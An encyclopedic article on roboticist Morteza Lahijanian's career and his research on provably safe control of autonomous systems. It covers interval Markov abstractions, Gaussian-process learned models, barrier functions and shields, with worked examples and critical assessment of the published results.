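# Morteza Lahijanian: career and research on safe autonomous systems

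## Education, posts, laboratory and honors

Morteza Lahijanian is a roboticist and control theorist at the University of Colorado Boulder (CU Boulder), where he is an associate professor of aerospace engineering sciences and directs a laboratory, the ARIA Systems group. He studies autonomous systems, meaning robots, vehicles and spacecraft that choose their own actions. He aims to compute controllers (the rules by which these machines pick their next actions) that come with a mathematical proof of safe behavior. In his CU Boulder faculty profile, *Morteza Lahijanian*, he gives his main research theme as "safety and soundness".

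In the abstract of a 2021 talk, CU Boulder's *Seminar*, Lahijanian wrote that autonomous systems are taking on more safety-critical work and using more AI components, and that their growing complexity makes it harder to guarantee anything about their decisions. His approach is to combine control theory and machine learning with formal methods, a set of techniques from computer science.

### Formal methods in one example

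Formal methods are mathematical techniques for stating exactly what a system must do and proving whether it does it. Engineers first used them on computer programs and digital circuits. Control theorists, according to Lahijanian, Andersson and Belta (2015) in *Formal Verification and Synthesis for Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*, usually checked complex models against simple requirements, such as whether a system of differential equations is stable. Formal methods typically need a simple model but can handle much richer requirements. Researchers in Lahijanian's field want to check complex models against rich requirements.

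Suppose a delivery robot in an office corridor must reach a certain room and must stay out of an open stairwell. A specification is a precise statement of that required behavior. Lahijanian usually writes his in temporal logic, a language for requirements about order and time. With G for "at every moment" and F for "at some moment", the robot's specification is

G(¬stairwell) ∧ F(room)

or, in words, "never the stairwell, and sooner or later the room". The first half is a safety requirement (something bad never happens) and the second a liveness requirement (something good eventually happens). A robot that never moves satisfies the first half perfectly, which is why the second half has to be there. A poster by Lahijanian, Frew and Zamani (2024), *Formal Methods and Machine Learning for Safe Control of Autonomous Systems*, has a sample mission of the same form, with one region to avoid and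 two to visit.

Wheels slip and sensors err, so nobody can guarantee this for a real robot, and the sensible thing is to ask for a probability. One sample request in the 2015 paper is to find every starting state from which a system will reach its goal without visiting a bad state, with a probability of at least 0.95.

This example of the calculation uses invented numbers. The robot is at a junction and has two possible moves. The direct move takes it to the room with probability 0.90 and into the stairwell with probability 0.04. For the cautious move, these probabilities are 0.70 and 0.01. With either move, the robot otherwise stays at the junction and can try again. This is a small Markov decision process (MDP), a model with finitely many states in which each action leads to the next state with known probabilities.

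Verification means checking whether a given system meets its specification. For example, a controller might always choose the direct move, which succeeds with probability 0.90 and leads back to the start with probability 0.06. Its probability *p* of eventually reaching the room safely satisfies *p* = 0.90 + 0.06*p*, so *p* ≈ 0.957. The controller therefore meets a requirement of 0.95 but not one of 0.97.

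Synthesis means computing a controller from the specification. Here the same sum for the cautious move gives 0.70/0.71, or about 0.986, so synthesis for the safest controller would return the cautious one. The answer changes if the specification requires the robot to arrive within two moves. The best plan is then to try the cautious move first and the direct move second (0.961), which beats two direct moves (0.954) and two cautious ones (0.903). This is hard to see by eye even with three states, and models of real robots have many more.

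A controller that comes out of such a calculation is correct by construction: its derivation from the model proves that it meets the specification on that model. If the floor is wetter than the model allows and the true chance of the stairwell is 0.10, the robot is in danger even though the proof is valid. *Beyond mundane*, CU Boulder's profile of Lahijanian, limits the role of testing in correct-by-construction design to validating the model, though that is still a large job. Real robots also move through continuous space, so the engineer needs an abstraction, a finite model that stands in for the continuous system and tracks the error this introduces. Lahijanian and his co-authors noted in 2015 that a perfectly equivalent finite model can be difficult or impossible to find, particularly when the system is random. Much of his later work is about what one can still prove without such a model.

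### From Berkeley to Boulder

Lahijanian earned a bachelor's degree in bioengineering at the University of California, Berkeley. He then earned a master's degree (2009) and a doctorate in mechanical engineering at Boston University, specializing in control theory and robotics.

Sean Andersson and Calin Belta jointly supervised Lahijanian's doctorate. His former University of Oxford staff page, *Morteza Lahijanian*, lists both as supervisors, and both their laboratories include him among their graduates. Andersson worked on systems and control theory, with applications in robotics, scanning probe microscopy and molecular dynamics. Belta worked on formal synthesis and verification and was interested in hybrid systems, which mix continuous motion with discrete switches. Andersson also led a National Science Foundation (NSF) grant, with Belta as co-investigator. Its abstract, Boston University's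 *DynSyst_Special_Topics*, proposes determining the probability that a random system meets a specification and automatically finding the input that maximizes this probability. This is almost a plan for the thesis, and both the abstract and the thesis end with mobile robots.

The dates of his degrees differ between sources. CU Boulder gives 2005 for the bachelor's degree and 2013 for the doctorate, while Oxford and the biography printed with the 2015 paper give 2004 and 2012. The roster of Belta's laboratory, *People*, lists him as a student from 2006 to 2012, and the roster of Andersson's laboratory, Boston University's *People*, also gives 2012. But Boston University's library dates his thesis, *Formal verification and control of discrete-time stochastic systems*, to 2013. He probably finished in 2012 and the formalities continued into the next year, in which case 2013 is the safer date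 for the doctorate. No similar evidence settles the date of the Berkeley bachelor's degree, which could be 2004 or 2005.

From 2013 to 2015 he was a postdoctoral research associate in computer science at Rice University, under Lydia Kavraki and Moshe Vardi. Kavraki works on motion planning, which computes paths that a robot can physically follow without hitting anything. Vardi is a logician and computer scientist who helped develop the methods for turning a temporal-logic formula into an automaton, a small machine that tracks how much of the task remains. A robot needs both motion planning and automata to carry out a complicated instruction in a cluttered room, and the experiments at Rice used both.

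He spent the next three years in the computer science department at Oxford, until July 2018. Oxford called him a research associate, though CU Boulder gives the title as research scientist. He worked on a mobile robotics project led by Paul Newman, whose field is robot navigation, with Ingmar Posner, Niki Trigoni and Marta Kwiatkowska as co-investigators. Kwiatkowska's research was close to his own. She works on probabilistic model checking, the automatic verification of systems that behave randomly, and the 2015 paper from his Boston research had already cited her work on interval Markov models, in which each transition probability is known only to lie between two bounds.

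CU Boulder hired Lahijanian in 2018 as an assistant professor in the Ann and H.J. Smead Department of Aerospace Engineering Sciences and promoted him to associate professor in 2025. He also holds a courtesy appointment in computer science and belongs to the university's Research and Engineering Center for Unmanned Vehicles.

His lists of research interests all include formal methods and control theory, but the other entries changed. In the 2015 biography, the applications are robotics and systems biology, the last interest connected to his Berkeley degree. Oxford's list adds game theory. By 2021, the list no longer includes systems biology but does include human-robot interaction. By 2024, it also includes machine learning, according to the biography for another talk (CU Boulder's *Seminar*).

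### The ARIA Systems group

ARIA now stands for "Assured, Reliable, and Interactive Autonomous". The biography for the September 2021 talk has "Robust" in place of "Reliable", although the talk's title was "Towards Assured, Reliable, and Interactive Autonomy". Both the 2024 biography and *Research In Focus*, a short CU Boulder video feature from later in 2021, use "Reliable". The two words mean different things in control theory, where a robust controller is one that tolerates errors in its model, but the choice does not seem to have affected the group's research.

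Lahijanian's group had nine PhD students in 2021, according to *Research In Focus*. CU Boulder's more recent notices name individual students but give no total. Two of them, Karan Muvvala and Qi Heng Ho, worked with Lahijanian on a 2025 study of robots that use regret to decide how far to cooperate with a person. Muvvala writes on his web page that in his third year in the group he worked on certifying the safety of systems modeled as neural networks and on using game theory to compute strategies for a robot arm that shares its workspace with a person.

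The ARIA Systems Group publishes code on GitHub. Several of the programs plan motion for many robots at once, each with its own physical limits on how it can move. One of these is built inside the Open Motion Planning Library, which Kavraki's laboratory at Rice maintains. Another produces plans with an explanation that a person can check. The group also shares a tool for certifying neural-network models and a toolbox for regret that accompanied a paper at a 2022 robotics conference.

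### Grants and joint projects

One of Lahijanian's early projects at Boulder concerned submarines. Its funding came from the Autonomous Systems Interdisciplinary Research Theme, which brings together CU Boulder engineers from different departments and funds the early stages of their ideas. He chose the sea because it is a hard case, where data links are poor, sensors work badly, and the robot is uncertain about nearly everything. In the scenario he described in *Beyond mundane*, a person steers the vehicle on a complicated mission, perhaps to study a school of fish, while the robot watches and gradually takes over low-level tasks such as staying off the seabed and not crowding the fish.

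Unlike the delivery robot above, which was given its specification, the submarine has to infer its specification from what the operator does. If it infers the wrong rule, a correct-by-construction controller will follow that rule, and no proof about the controller can prevent this error.

Eric Frew, an aerospace engineer who had earlier run the center for unmanned vehicles, directed the theme from 2018 to 2022. Majid Zamani, a computer scientist who works on verifying and controlling systems from data, was also a member. In October 2020 the university announced a $1.2 million NSF project (award 2039062) with Zamani as principal investigator and Lahijanian and Frew as co-investigators. According to CU Boulder's *NSF grants aim to improve security and safety of autonomous cars*, the three wanted to transfer a safety controller developed for one kind of vehicle to another kind, or to a new environment,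 while keeping the original guarantee. They planned to test it on underwater and aerial vehicles. Their main tool was the Gaussian process, which learns a function from data and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction.

Lahijanian was listed first on the project's poster at NSF's March 2024 meeting of grant holders in this field. The poster's one-line case for the project is "Machine Learning is powerful, yet fallible; Formal methods are rigorous, yet inflexible."

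The largest sum connected with Lahijanian is $5.54 million, from a five-year cooperative agreement that CU Boulder won from the Air Force Research Laboratory in July 2022. Most of the project lies outside his field. Its leader, Marcus Holzinger, specializes in space domain awareness, the detection and tracking of objects in orbit, and the agreement extends that work to the region around the Moon, which existing tracking networks do not cover. Lahijanian leads the part on spacecraft autonomy, and another part deals with hypersonic flight. CU Boulder names four more faculty partners (Natasha Bosanac, Tim Minton, Hanspeter Schaub and Dan Scheeres), and about ten doctoral and postdoctoral researchers were working across the project when Stars and Stripes (2023) reported on it. So neither the $5.54 million nor the NSF figure measures the ARIA group's own budget.

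Lahijanian told the newspaper, in explaining his part of the project, that a person on the ground now looks at every orbit, decides by hand what each satellite should do, and sends the commands. He would like that person to state the tasks once, to a single satellite, and have the satellites relay the message and decide among themselves how to carry it out. In terms of the corridor example, the operator would supply the specification and the spacecraft would do the synthesis.

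He told CU Boulder that the research could produce trustworthy, fully autonomous spacecraft and so remove the need for humans, whom he called "typically the source of errors". This seems too strong, because somebody still has to state the tasks, and a mistake in stating them would affect every satellite at once. He is more careful on this point when describing the submarine project, where he starts from the difficulty of finding out what the operator wants.

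### Honors

The 2021 biography lists four honors: the Ella Mae Lawrence R. Quarles Physical Science Achievement Award, the Jack White Engineering Physics Award, an NSF Fellowship and a Wadham College Research Fellowship. It does not give years for any of them, name the grantors of the Quarles and White awards, or specify which NSF fellowship he received. Wadham is a college of the University of Oxford, so he very likely held that fellowship while he was there, between 2015 and 2018.

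The biography for the 2024 talk doesn't mention the honors, and CU Boulder's news items about him report grants, talks and press coverage but no later prize for a paper or for teaching. The most recent item, *Making robot-human interactions safer* (2026), announced that the American Society of Mechanical Engineers had published a feature on the regret study. CPS-VO, a site for researchers in cyber-physical systems, lists Zamani as the lead investigator on its project page *CAREER*, which covers an NSF grant for the data-driven verification and control of those systems. The grant, of a type NSF gives to promising junior faculty, is easy to credit to Lahijanian by mistake because its subject is close to his own.

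## Proofs and computed case studies from Boston and Oxford

The corridor robot had three states and known probabilities. In his 2013 thesis, Lahijanian reduced the control of a continuous, noisy system to a similar calculation in three steps. He built a finite Markov model of the system, expressed the specification in terms of that model, and computed the controller most likely to satisfy the specification. His 2015 journal paper with Andersson and Belta describes the method in detail.

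### Why the model needs intervals

The systems in the paper move in time steps, according to

*x*ₖ₊₁ = *F*ₐ(*x*ₖ, *w*ₖ)

where *x* is the state, *w* is random noise with a known distribution, and *a* is the controller's choice among several possible dynamics. Lahijanian and colleagues divide the space of states into finitely many straight-edged regions, and each region becomes one state of the model.

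A Markov decision process gives an exact probability for each possible next state, given the current state and action. But when a state represents a region, the chance of moving to a neighboring region differs from point to point. Engineers have typically used simulation to estimate a single probability for the whole region. That estimate might suit the middle of the region and be quite wrong near an edge, in which case a proof about the model doesn't hold for a machine that starts there.

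An interval Markov model (an interval MDP, if the controller has actions to choose from) instead records the lowest and highest probability over the whole region:

lower bound (*q* to *q*′) = min over *x* in *q* of Pr(next state in *q*′ | *x*)

upper bound (*q* to *q*′) = max over *x* in *q* of Pr(next state in *q*′ | *x*)

The model then includes every row of probabilities that stays within the bounds and sums to one. The system's true row is among them wherever the system is in the region. The intervals are therefore sound, meaning that if the specification holds for all the rows, it holds for the system. But the model is pessimistic, because it also includes rows that the system could never produce.

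In the worst case, an adversary picks a row within the bounds each time the system enters a region. The adversary may pick differently on each visit because the system may come back to a different point. The worst-case calculation ranks the states from least to most promising and gives as much probability as the bounds allow to the least promising states first. Reversing the order gives the best case. Repeating these calculations step by step produces a lower and an upper bound on the probability of meeting the specification from each region.

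### The four-state example

The paper's first example has states q0, q1, q2 and q3 and no actions. From q0 the system moves to q1 with a probability between 0.58 and 0.61, or to q2 with a probability between 0.39 and 0.41. Because these two probabilities must sum to one, the probability of moving to q1 is at least 1 − 0.41 = 0.59, so the printed lower bound of 0.58 is unattainable. From q1 the system moves to q2 with a probability between 0.15 and 0.20, and the other transitions from q1 allow both bounds to be reached. The path q0, q1, q2 therefore has a probability between 0.59 × 0.15 = 0.0885 and 0.61 × 0.20 = 0.122.

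Suppose a specification requires this path to have a probability of at least 0.08. Then q0 definitely satisfies it. If the requirement is 0.13, q0 never does. If it is 0.10, the threshold lies between the bounds and q0 goes into the "possibly" group. The method sorts every region this way. The model is too coarse to decide the "possibly" regions, where some points may satisfy the specification while others don't. To be safe, the authors treat regions still in this group at the end as failures.

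Another example in the paper adds a choice between actions. The system must reach q2 within two steps and stay out of q3. At q1, one action leads to q2 with probability 0.15 to 0.20 and the other with probability 0.50 to 0.56. The controller takes the second because synthesis maximizes the lower bound. From q0, the system stays where it is with probability at most 0.05 and otherwise goes to q1, so the guaranteed probability of success from q0 is 0.95 × 0.50, or about 0.48, and the upper bound is 0.56.

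### Splitting regions, and what it cost

Refinement tightens bounds that are too wide to be useful by using smaller regions. The 2015 algorithm first looks for parts of a region from which every value of the noise leads to the same neighbor. Moves from these parts have a probability of exactly one instead of an interval, so the algorithm splits them off before trying cruder methods.

The authors also prove a limit on how fast the uncertainty can grow. If the widest one-step interval is ε and no state has more than *N* possible successors, the gap between the bounds after *k* steps is at most ε(*N* + *N*² + … + *N*ᵏ). With ε = 0.01 and *N* = 4, this limit is a useful 0.04 after one step, but after five it is 13.64, which is uninformative because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. Users can therefore rely on the theorem to decide when to stop splitting only for very short specifications.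 For longer ones, the authors recompute the bounds after every split.

They tried this on a square four units wide, divided into sixteen regions, some of which were obstacles or destinations. The system was linear and two-dimensional, with noise of up to 0.4 units in each direction. They wrote three specifications in probabilistic computation tree logic, a temporal logic whose formulas set thresholds on probabilities. The second, for example, is

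P≥0.90 [¬obstacle U destination]

or "with probability at least 0.90, no obstacle until the destination" (U stands for "until"). The first asked for a probability below 0.05 of entering an obstacle at the next step, and the third combined the two. They allowed a gap of at most 0.05 between the bounds for the undecided regions. Verification took 4.8 hours for the first specification, which needed 310 states, and 51.4 hours for the other two, which shared a model with 1,163 states.

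For synthesis, the controller could switch between three linear dynamics. The final model had 4,489 states after 609 rounds of refinement. The abstraction took 114.8 hours, the refinement 252.6 hours and the synthesis itself 2.2 hours. This two-dimensional problem therefore took more than fifteen days of computing. Less than one percent of that time went to searching for a controller, and the rest went to building a sufficiently good finite model.

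In the verification study, the authors calculated the minima and maxima by checking points 0.01 units apart. A lower value could lie between two such points, so the computed bounds approximate the exact ones in the theorems, and the theorems' guarantee doesn't strictly apply to them. The error is probably tiny, but the method's appeal is that its bounds are supposed to be guaranteed.

### The objection from dimension

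Dividing each axis into ten slices gives a two-dimensional system a hundred regions and a six-dimensional one a million. A drone's position, velocity, orientation and rates of rotation make up twelve dimensions. Mathiesen, Haesaert and Laurenti (2024) point out in *Scalable control synthesis for stochastic systems via structural IMDP abstractions* that memory grows even faster, because an interval model generally stores bounds for every pair of regions. With a million regions, it would store bounds for a trillion pairs for each action.

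In their introduction, Lahijanian, Andersson and Belta write that their framework avoids this explosion of states, but they later concede that it could suffer from the "curse of dimensionality" when the user demands narrow bounds. The concession seems more accurate, since both case studies have only two dimensions and one still took two weeks.

In 2019, an Oxford group that included Lahijanian, Alessandro Abate and Marta Kwiatkowska narrowed the problem to systems with linear dynamics and Gaussian noise, in which the controller switches between modes (Cauchi, Laurenti and colleagues, 2019, *Efficiency through Uncertainty*). They rotated and rescaled the space so that the noise was independent and equally strong in every direction, then laid the grid in this new space. A probability that used to require a multidimensional integral becomes a product of one-dimensional terms, one for each axis,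 with a known formula. The logarithm of this product is concave, so any local maximum is also the global maximum, and standard optimization software can find the exact bounds. This removes the step that had taken most of the time in the Boston work.

The synthesis is again a game against an adversary. The guaranteed probability *p*(*q*) of success from region *q* satisfies

*p*(*q*) = max over actions *a* of min over allowed rows γ of Σ γ(*q*′) *p*(*q*′)

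with *p* = 1 once the system has met the specification. Because the discretization error sits inside the intervals, it doesn't pile up separately with each time step. The authors compared their method with FAUST², an earlier tool that Abate had helped to write and that does keep a separate error term. On a two-dimensional safety problem with 3,721 regions, the new method's worst error was 0.068, against 0.832 for FAUST², and it took 3,973 seconds against 7,538. On a 361-region grid FAUST² reported an error of 1, which means that it guaranteed nothing, while the interval method's error was 0.211.

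For a two-dimensional synthesis problem with two modes and the specification "never red until green", the model had 3,612 states and the whole computation took 5,434 seconds, about an hour and a half. The Boston synthesis had taken some 370 hours with a model of similar size. The system, noise, computer and programming language all differed, so the difference in time doesn't measure the improvement in the method alone, but hardware is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

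The paper's largest case, the basis for its claim to handle more than ten variables, has eleven continuous variables. The model had 8,190 states and took 25,500 seconds, about seven hours, to verify, compared with half an hour for ten variables. The claim needs some qualification because the variables don't influence each other, there is a single mode and so no controller to find, and the grid is extremely coarse, with cells half as wide as the whole domain. The specification is to stay inside a box for fifty steps. Cauchi and colleagues list the gap between the bounds, 0.003, but not the bounds themselves. In their first case study, the gap shrinks to zero over long horizons because the chance of staying in the box does too, so a small gap doesn't necessarily mean a safe system. The eleven-variable result shows that the algorithm runs at that size, but it is weak evidence that a designer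 could get a useful controller for an eleven-variable robot.

### Tighter models and larger ones

Recent work has addressed two weaknesses, the looseness of intervals and the size of the models. Gracia and Lahijanian (2025) illustrate the first in *Beyond Interval MDPs* with an example that divides the noise into five equally likely slices. One slice always sends the system into either region 5 or region 6, so the two together must receive a probability of at least 0.2. Neither region is certain to receive any of it, so each has a lower bound of zero, and the interval model lets the adversary assign zero probability to both. Their set-valued model assigns the 0.2 to the pair and lets the adversary decide only how to divide it.

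They proved that for the same regions and noise slices the set-valued bounds are never looser than the interval ones. In a three-dimensional vehicle model with 27,001 states, the average guaranteed probability of success rose from 0.479 to 0.707. Their study of temperature control in a building, where each room adds a dimension, shows what tighter bounds can and can't do about scale:

| Rooms | States | Average gap, interval | Average gap, set-valued | Memory, interval | Memory, set-valued |
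|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 145 | 0.031 | 0.013 | under 0.001 GB | under 0.001 GB |
| 3 | 1,729 | 0.066 | 0.015 | 0.004 GB | 0.004 GB |
| 4 | 20,737 | 0.150 | 0.021 | 0.200 GB | 0.544 GB |

The set-valued gap hardly widens as rooms are added, but the number of states grows twelvefold with each room. At that rate, six rooms would need about three million states.

Gracia and Lahijanian (2026) proved in *On the Optimality of Uncertain MDP Abstractions* that, for set-valued models, both bounds converge to the best achievable probability as the regions shrink. For nonlinear systems, interval models built in the usual way, from the set of states reachable in one step, have no such guarantee, and finer regions can even make the bounds worse. In a mild case from the 2025 experiments, the interval model's average gap stayed at 0.064 when the number of states rose from 2,026 to 3,601. The Oxford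 paper's claim that its error vanishes on an infinitely fine grid is compatible with the new result, because that claim concerns linear systems whose bounds are exact.

Progress on model size has come mainly from Lahijanian's former co-authors. Mathiesen and colleagues showed that if the noise acts independently along each axis, the model can store the probabilities for each axis separately. A four-by-five grid then needs 9 entries per region and action instead of 20, and a grid with six axes of ten slices each needs 60 instead of a million. This reduces the memory needed for each region but not the number of regions. Mathiesen and colleagues computed controllers with a guaranteed success probability above 0.95 for systems with six and seven dimensions, on which the existing tools returned trivial bounds. Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic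 Systems*, applied the idea to models built from data and used up to 23 times less memory than a standard interval model. They tested up to four dimensions and still describe the curse of dimensionality as a significant obstacle.

### A guarantee about equations

The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) lists accurate knowledge of the system's model as a requirement for building a finite abstraction, and the 2026 convergence theorem assumes a fully known system. If the equations and noise distribution are correct, a sound lower bound of 0.95 covers every starting point in a region and every sequence of disturbances, weighted by its probability, which no number of test runs could establish.

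In their 2025 experiments, Gracia and Lahijanian drew 100 starting regions at random for each case and simulated 1,000 trajectories from each region. The average success rate always fell between the computed bounds. This is good evidence that the software implements the theorems correctly, but the simulations used the same equations as the bounds, so they can't show whether those equations are correct. In the case of the wet corridor floor, a simulation of this kind would agree with the proof, and both would be wrong.

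## Guarantees for systems learned from data

All the calculations so far start from known equations of motion. Engineers often don't have these equations, for instance when they don't know how slippery the floor is or when a neural network steers the vehicle. In such cases, Lahijanian learns a model of the motion from recorded data and accounts for the model's error in the final guarantee.

In a 2021 talk, according to CU Boulder's *Towards Assured, Reliable, and Interactive Autonomy*, Lahijanian presented a way to compute correct-by-construction controllers using Gaussian regression and finite abstraction. In his abstract for an October 2024 talk, CU Boulder's *Safe Autonomy*, he wrote that machine learning lets a system adapt but often lacks guarantees, that control theory can ensure stability but struggles in complex, uncertain settings, and that high-level plans may not fit real-world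 constraints. He argued that formal methods can bridge these gaps.

The full title of the 2024 talk includes the question "Are We There Yet?" Lahijanian's abstract mentions "our progress" and practical challenges but doesn't give a yes or no answer. A satellite paper he posted the same month suggests that the answer was "not yet," because its method could guarantee safety for two minutes but not indefinitely.

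### From data points to transition intervals

In a 2024 poster, Lahijanian and colleagues divide the method into four steps. They learn a model with an error bound, turn it into an interval Markov model, verify the system or synthesize a controller, and then use data from operation to improve the result.

Jackson, Laurenti and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Gaussian Process Regression*, describe the learning step in detail. From recorded pairs of a state and the state that followed it, a Gaussian process computes a prediction μ(*x*) for every state *x* and a standard deviation σ(*x*), which is small near the data and grows away from it. The usual reading of σ as a bell curve assumes that the true motion *f* is itself a random draw from the Gaussian process. Jackson and colleagues don't assume this. They use a theorem by which, with probability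 at least 1 − δ,

|μ(*x*) − *f*(*x*)| ≤ β σ(*x*) for every *x* in the domain

The factor β depends on the noise, the amount of data, δ, and a number *B* that limits how wildly *f* can vary.

Suppose the model predicts that a robot's next position will be 2.0, with an error of at most 0.1, and that noise then moves the robot by up to 0.5 in either direction, with all values equally likely. If the position before noise is 2.1, the robot lands below 2.3 when the noise is below 0.2, which has probability 0.7. If it is 1.9, the noise must be below 0.4, which has probability 0.9. The transition interval for landing below 2.3 is therefore 0.7 to 0.9.

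Two further adjustments widen the interval. A region contains many starting points, and if their predictions run from 1.95 to 2.05, the interval becomes 0.65 to 0.95. If the error bound holds with only 95% probability, the method multiplies the original interval's lower end by 0.95, giving 0.665, and raises its upper end to 0.905, as if the robot always landed below 2.3 when the bound fails. The rest of the calculation is the same as for a known system.

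The group's first paper on this approach, *Safety Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Gaussian Process Regression* (Jackson, Laurenti and colleagues, 2020), dealt only with safety, while the 2022 version handles temporal logic. The group used 2,000 data points and 16,384 regions to find the states from which a two-dimensional nonlinear system reaches a destination without meeting an obstacle, with probability at least 0.95. This took 91.2 hours, mostly to bound the predictions and errors for each region.

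Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2025) try to reduce this computation in *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space*. They train a neural network, the encoder, to compress each state into two numbers, and build the grid in this smaller space. Different states can land on the same compressed point and then move apart, so the Gaussian process has to predict a set of next points instead of one. The finite model records which moves are possible but not their probabilities, and a region passes if every possible path from it meets the specification.

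Their largest case is a robot that steers around obstacles with a neural-network controller. Its state has 26 dimensions, two for position and 24 for range readings. The method verified about 48% of the compressed space, and building the finite model took 6,239 seconds on average (about 1.7 hours). But the obstacles are fixed and the readings have no noise, so the position determines all 24 readings, and the system has only two independent dimensions. It is impressive that the encoder found them, but this doesn't show that the method could handle a drone with twelve independent variables.

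A smaller, three-dimensional example is better evidence of real compression, because all three dimensions affect the system's motion. The method compressed the system to two dimensions and verified almost the entire compressed space in 495 seconds, while verification with a model learned in the original space could not show that the system reaches its goal. Reed and colleagues leave noise and controller synthesis as open problems.

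### Barrier functions

The second route replaces the finite model with a single function. A barrier function assigns each state a number that is never negative. The number is at most η wherever the system may start and at least 1 wherever it is unsafe. If it rises by no more than β per step on average from any safe state, then

probability of staying safe for *N* steps ≥ 1 − (η + β*N*)

For the corridor robot, let η be 0.01 and β be 0.002. After twenty steps, the barrier's average value is at most 0.05. A nonnegative quantity with that average can be 1 or more at most 5% of the time, and a standard theorem extends this limit to the whole run. The robot therefore stays out of the stairwell with probability at least 0.95. This guaranteed probability falls with every step and reaches zero after 495. Failing to find a barrier does not show whether the system is safe, as *Data-Driven Formal Methods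 for Complex Dynamical Systems* points out.

The group introduced this approach for neural-network models in *Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Dynamic Systems via Stochastic Barrier Functions* (Mazouz, Muvvala and colleagues, 2022). *Piecewise Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2025) moves from checking systems to controlling them. *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems* (2026), by the same three researchers, extends the work to tasks with a goal to reach.

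Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2024) combined barriers with learned models in *Error Bounds For Gaussian Process Regression Under Bounded Support Noise*. Their Gaussian process uses a deep kernel, in which a neural network first transforms the inputs. One test system was a simulated pendulum, a two-dimensional system. The data came from runs under the best controller on a public leaderboard, with added noise. For a pendulum starting close to upright, they computed a one-step safety probability of 0.999 in 136 seconds. They computed the same probability for a four-dimensional linear system in 451 seconds.

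Both results hold with 95% confidence, which accounts for the chance that the data were misleading and is separate from the safety probability. With an error bound that holds with certainty, the pendulum's guaranteed safety probability falls to 0.923. The barrier's value can then rise by 0.077 per step, so the guarantee over ten steps is only about 0.23.

### Shields

Barriers and finite models can certify a controller before anyone uses it, while a shield works as the controller runs. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a shield as a list of permitted actions for each state, and the shield overrides the controller only when the chosen action isn't on the list. Shields suit controllers trained by reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method that can produce good performance without any guarantee.

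At the corridor junction, the direct move eventually leads to the stairwell with a probability of about 0.043, compared with about 0.014 for the cautious move. If the designer tolerates a probability of 0.03, the shield blocks the direct move and permits the cautious one.

*Shielded Deep Reinforcement Learning for Complex Spacecraft Tasking* (Reed, Schaub and Lahijanian, 2024) proposed three shield designs for spacecraft. The guarantees applied to a finite model estimated from data, not necessarily to the spacecraft. *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics* (Reed and Lahijanian, 2024) tried to close this gap by learning the motion with a deep kernel and building an interval model that includes the learning error. Its algorithm starts with every action permitted, removes those whose worst-case probability of a violation reaches the limit, and recalculates until nothing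 changes. If this would remove every action in a state, it keeps the safest one.

They tested the method on a simulated Earth-observing satellite with 35 operating modes, such as pointing at the sun, sending data down and photographing a target. Six variables described its safety, including battery power, wheel speed and rates of rotation. They generated 125,000 data points for each mode, or about 4.4 million in all. The finite model had 51,450 states and took 17 hours to build. Building the shield then took under five minutes.

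The specification required the satellite to remain safe for the next two one-minute steps, with a probability of violation below 0.05. The shield guaranteed this from 59.6% of the states, and for 20.4% no action could guarantee it. Reed and Lahijanian then simulated 1,000 satellites that chose their actions at random for up to ten orbits, or about fifteen hours. No satellite failed with the shield, whereas all of them failed early without it, usually from loss of power.

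The absence of failures in 1,000 trials is strong evidence that the shield works in the simulator, and suggests a true failure rate below about 0.3%. The trials support safety over fifteen hours, but the proof does not. It guarantees a 0.95 probability of safety for every two minutes, which multiplied over fifteen hours comes to practically zero. When the researchers required safety at all times, the algorithm found no safe action in any state. They suspect that six variables describe the satellite too crudely, since the wheel-speed variable, for example, leaves out the direction of spin.

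### What data alone cannot confirm

All three routes depend on *B*, the limit on how wildly the unknown motion can vary. *B* bounds a norm, a single number that measures a function's size and roughness relative to the kernel, which is the rule a Gaussian process uses to set how closely the values at two points should agree. Data alone can't establish this limit, because two functions can agree at every recorded point while one has a sharp spike in between, where the robot could fall down the stairs.

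Researchers in safe Bayesian optimization have pressed this objection hardest. Their field uses the same error bounds to choose experiments that avoid dangerous settings. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) finds that numerical methods can generally estimate the norm only from below, but safety requires an upper bound. According to *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), assuming that the norm is finite is usually harmless, but assuming a known upper bound is "a severe limitation". It cites experiments that showed significant safety violations when the bound was wrong. *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (2025), a review, also describes the problem as largely unsolved.

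Jackson and colleagues offered two replies in 2022. One is that the assumption isn't very restrictive, because functions with a finite norm can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes. This is true for common kernels, but the norms may grow without limit as the approximations get closer, so this argument doesn't provide a value for *B*.

Their other reply is a formula. It states that the norm is at most the function's largest absolute value divided by the square root of the kernel's smallest value on the domain. An engineer could then find *B* from a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the function changes. However, the formula is false as stated, because a function can be small everywhere and still rough. A counterexample on the interval from 0 to 1, with the kernel exp(−(*x* − *x*′)²/2), is

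*f*(*x*) = exp(−*x*²/2) − exp(−(*x* − 0.1)²/2)

The largest absolute value of *f* is about 0.060, so the formula gives an upper bound of 0.078 on the norm, but the true norm is √(2 − 2*e*^(−0.005)), or about 0.100. The proof compares two tables of numbers entry by entry, which doesn't establish the required inequality. Reed and colleagues cite the same technique as a formal way to bound *B*, so their 2024 paper has the same gap. A generous but unproven guess for *B* may well be large enough for a smooth physical system.

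The group's newer work is more convincing on noise. Reed and colleagues argue that real noise has limits, because a physical system can't travel an infinite distance in one step. They split the prediction error into a part that would exist without noise and a part due to noise, and bound each separately. This removes one hard-to-estimate constant from the older probabilistic bounds, though *B* stays. The table gives average errors and bounds for their deep-kernel models, with the probabilistic bounds at 95%:

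| System | Actual error | New probabilistic bound | New certain bound | Older certain bound | Best older probabilistic bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D linear | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 2.72 |
| 2D nonlinear | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 3.79 |
| 3D car | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 2.82 |
| 5D car | 0.06 | 0.40 | 1.43 | 1.54 | 4.34 |

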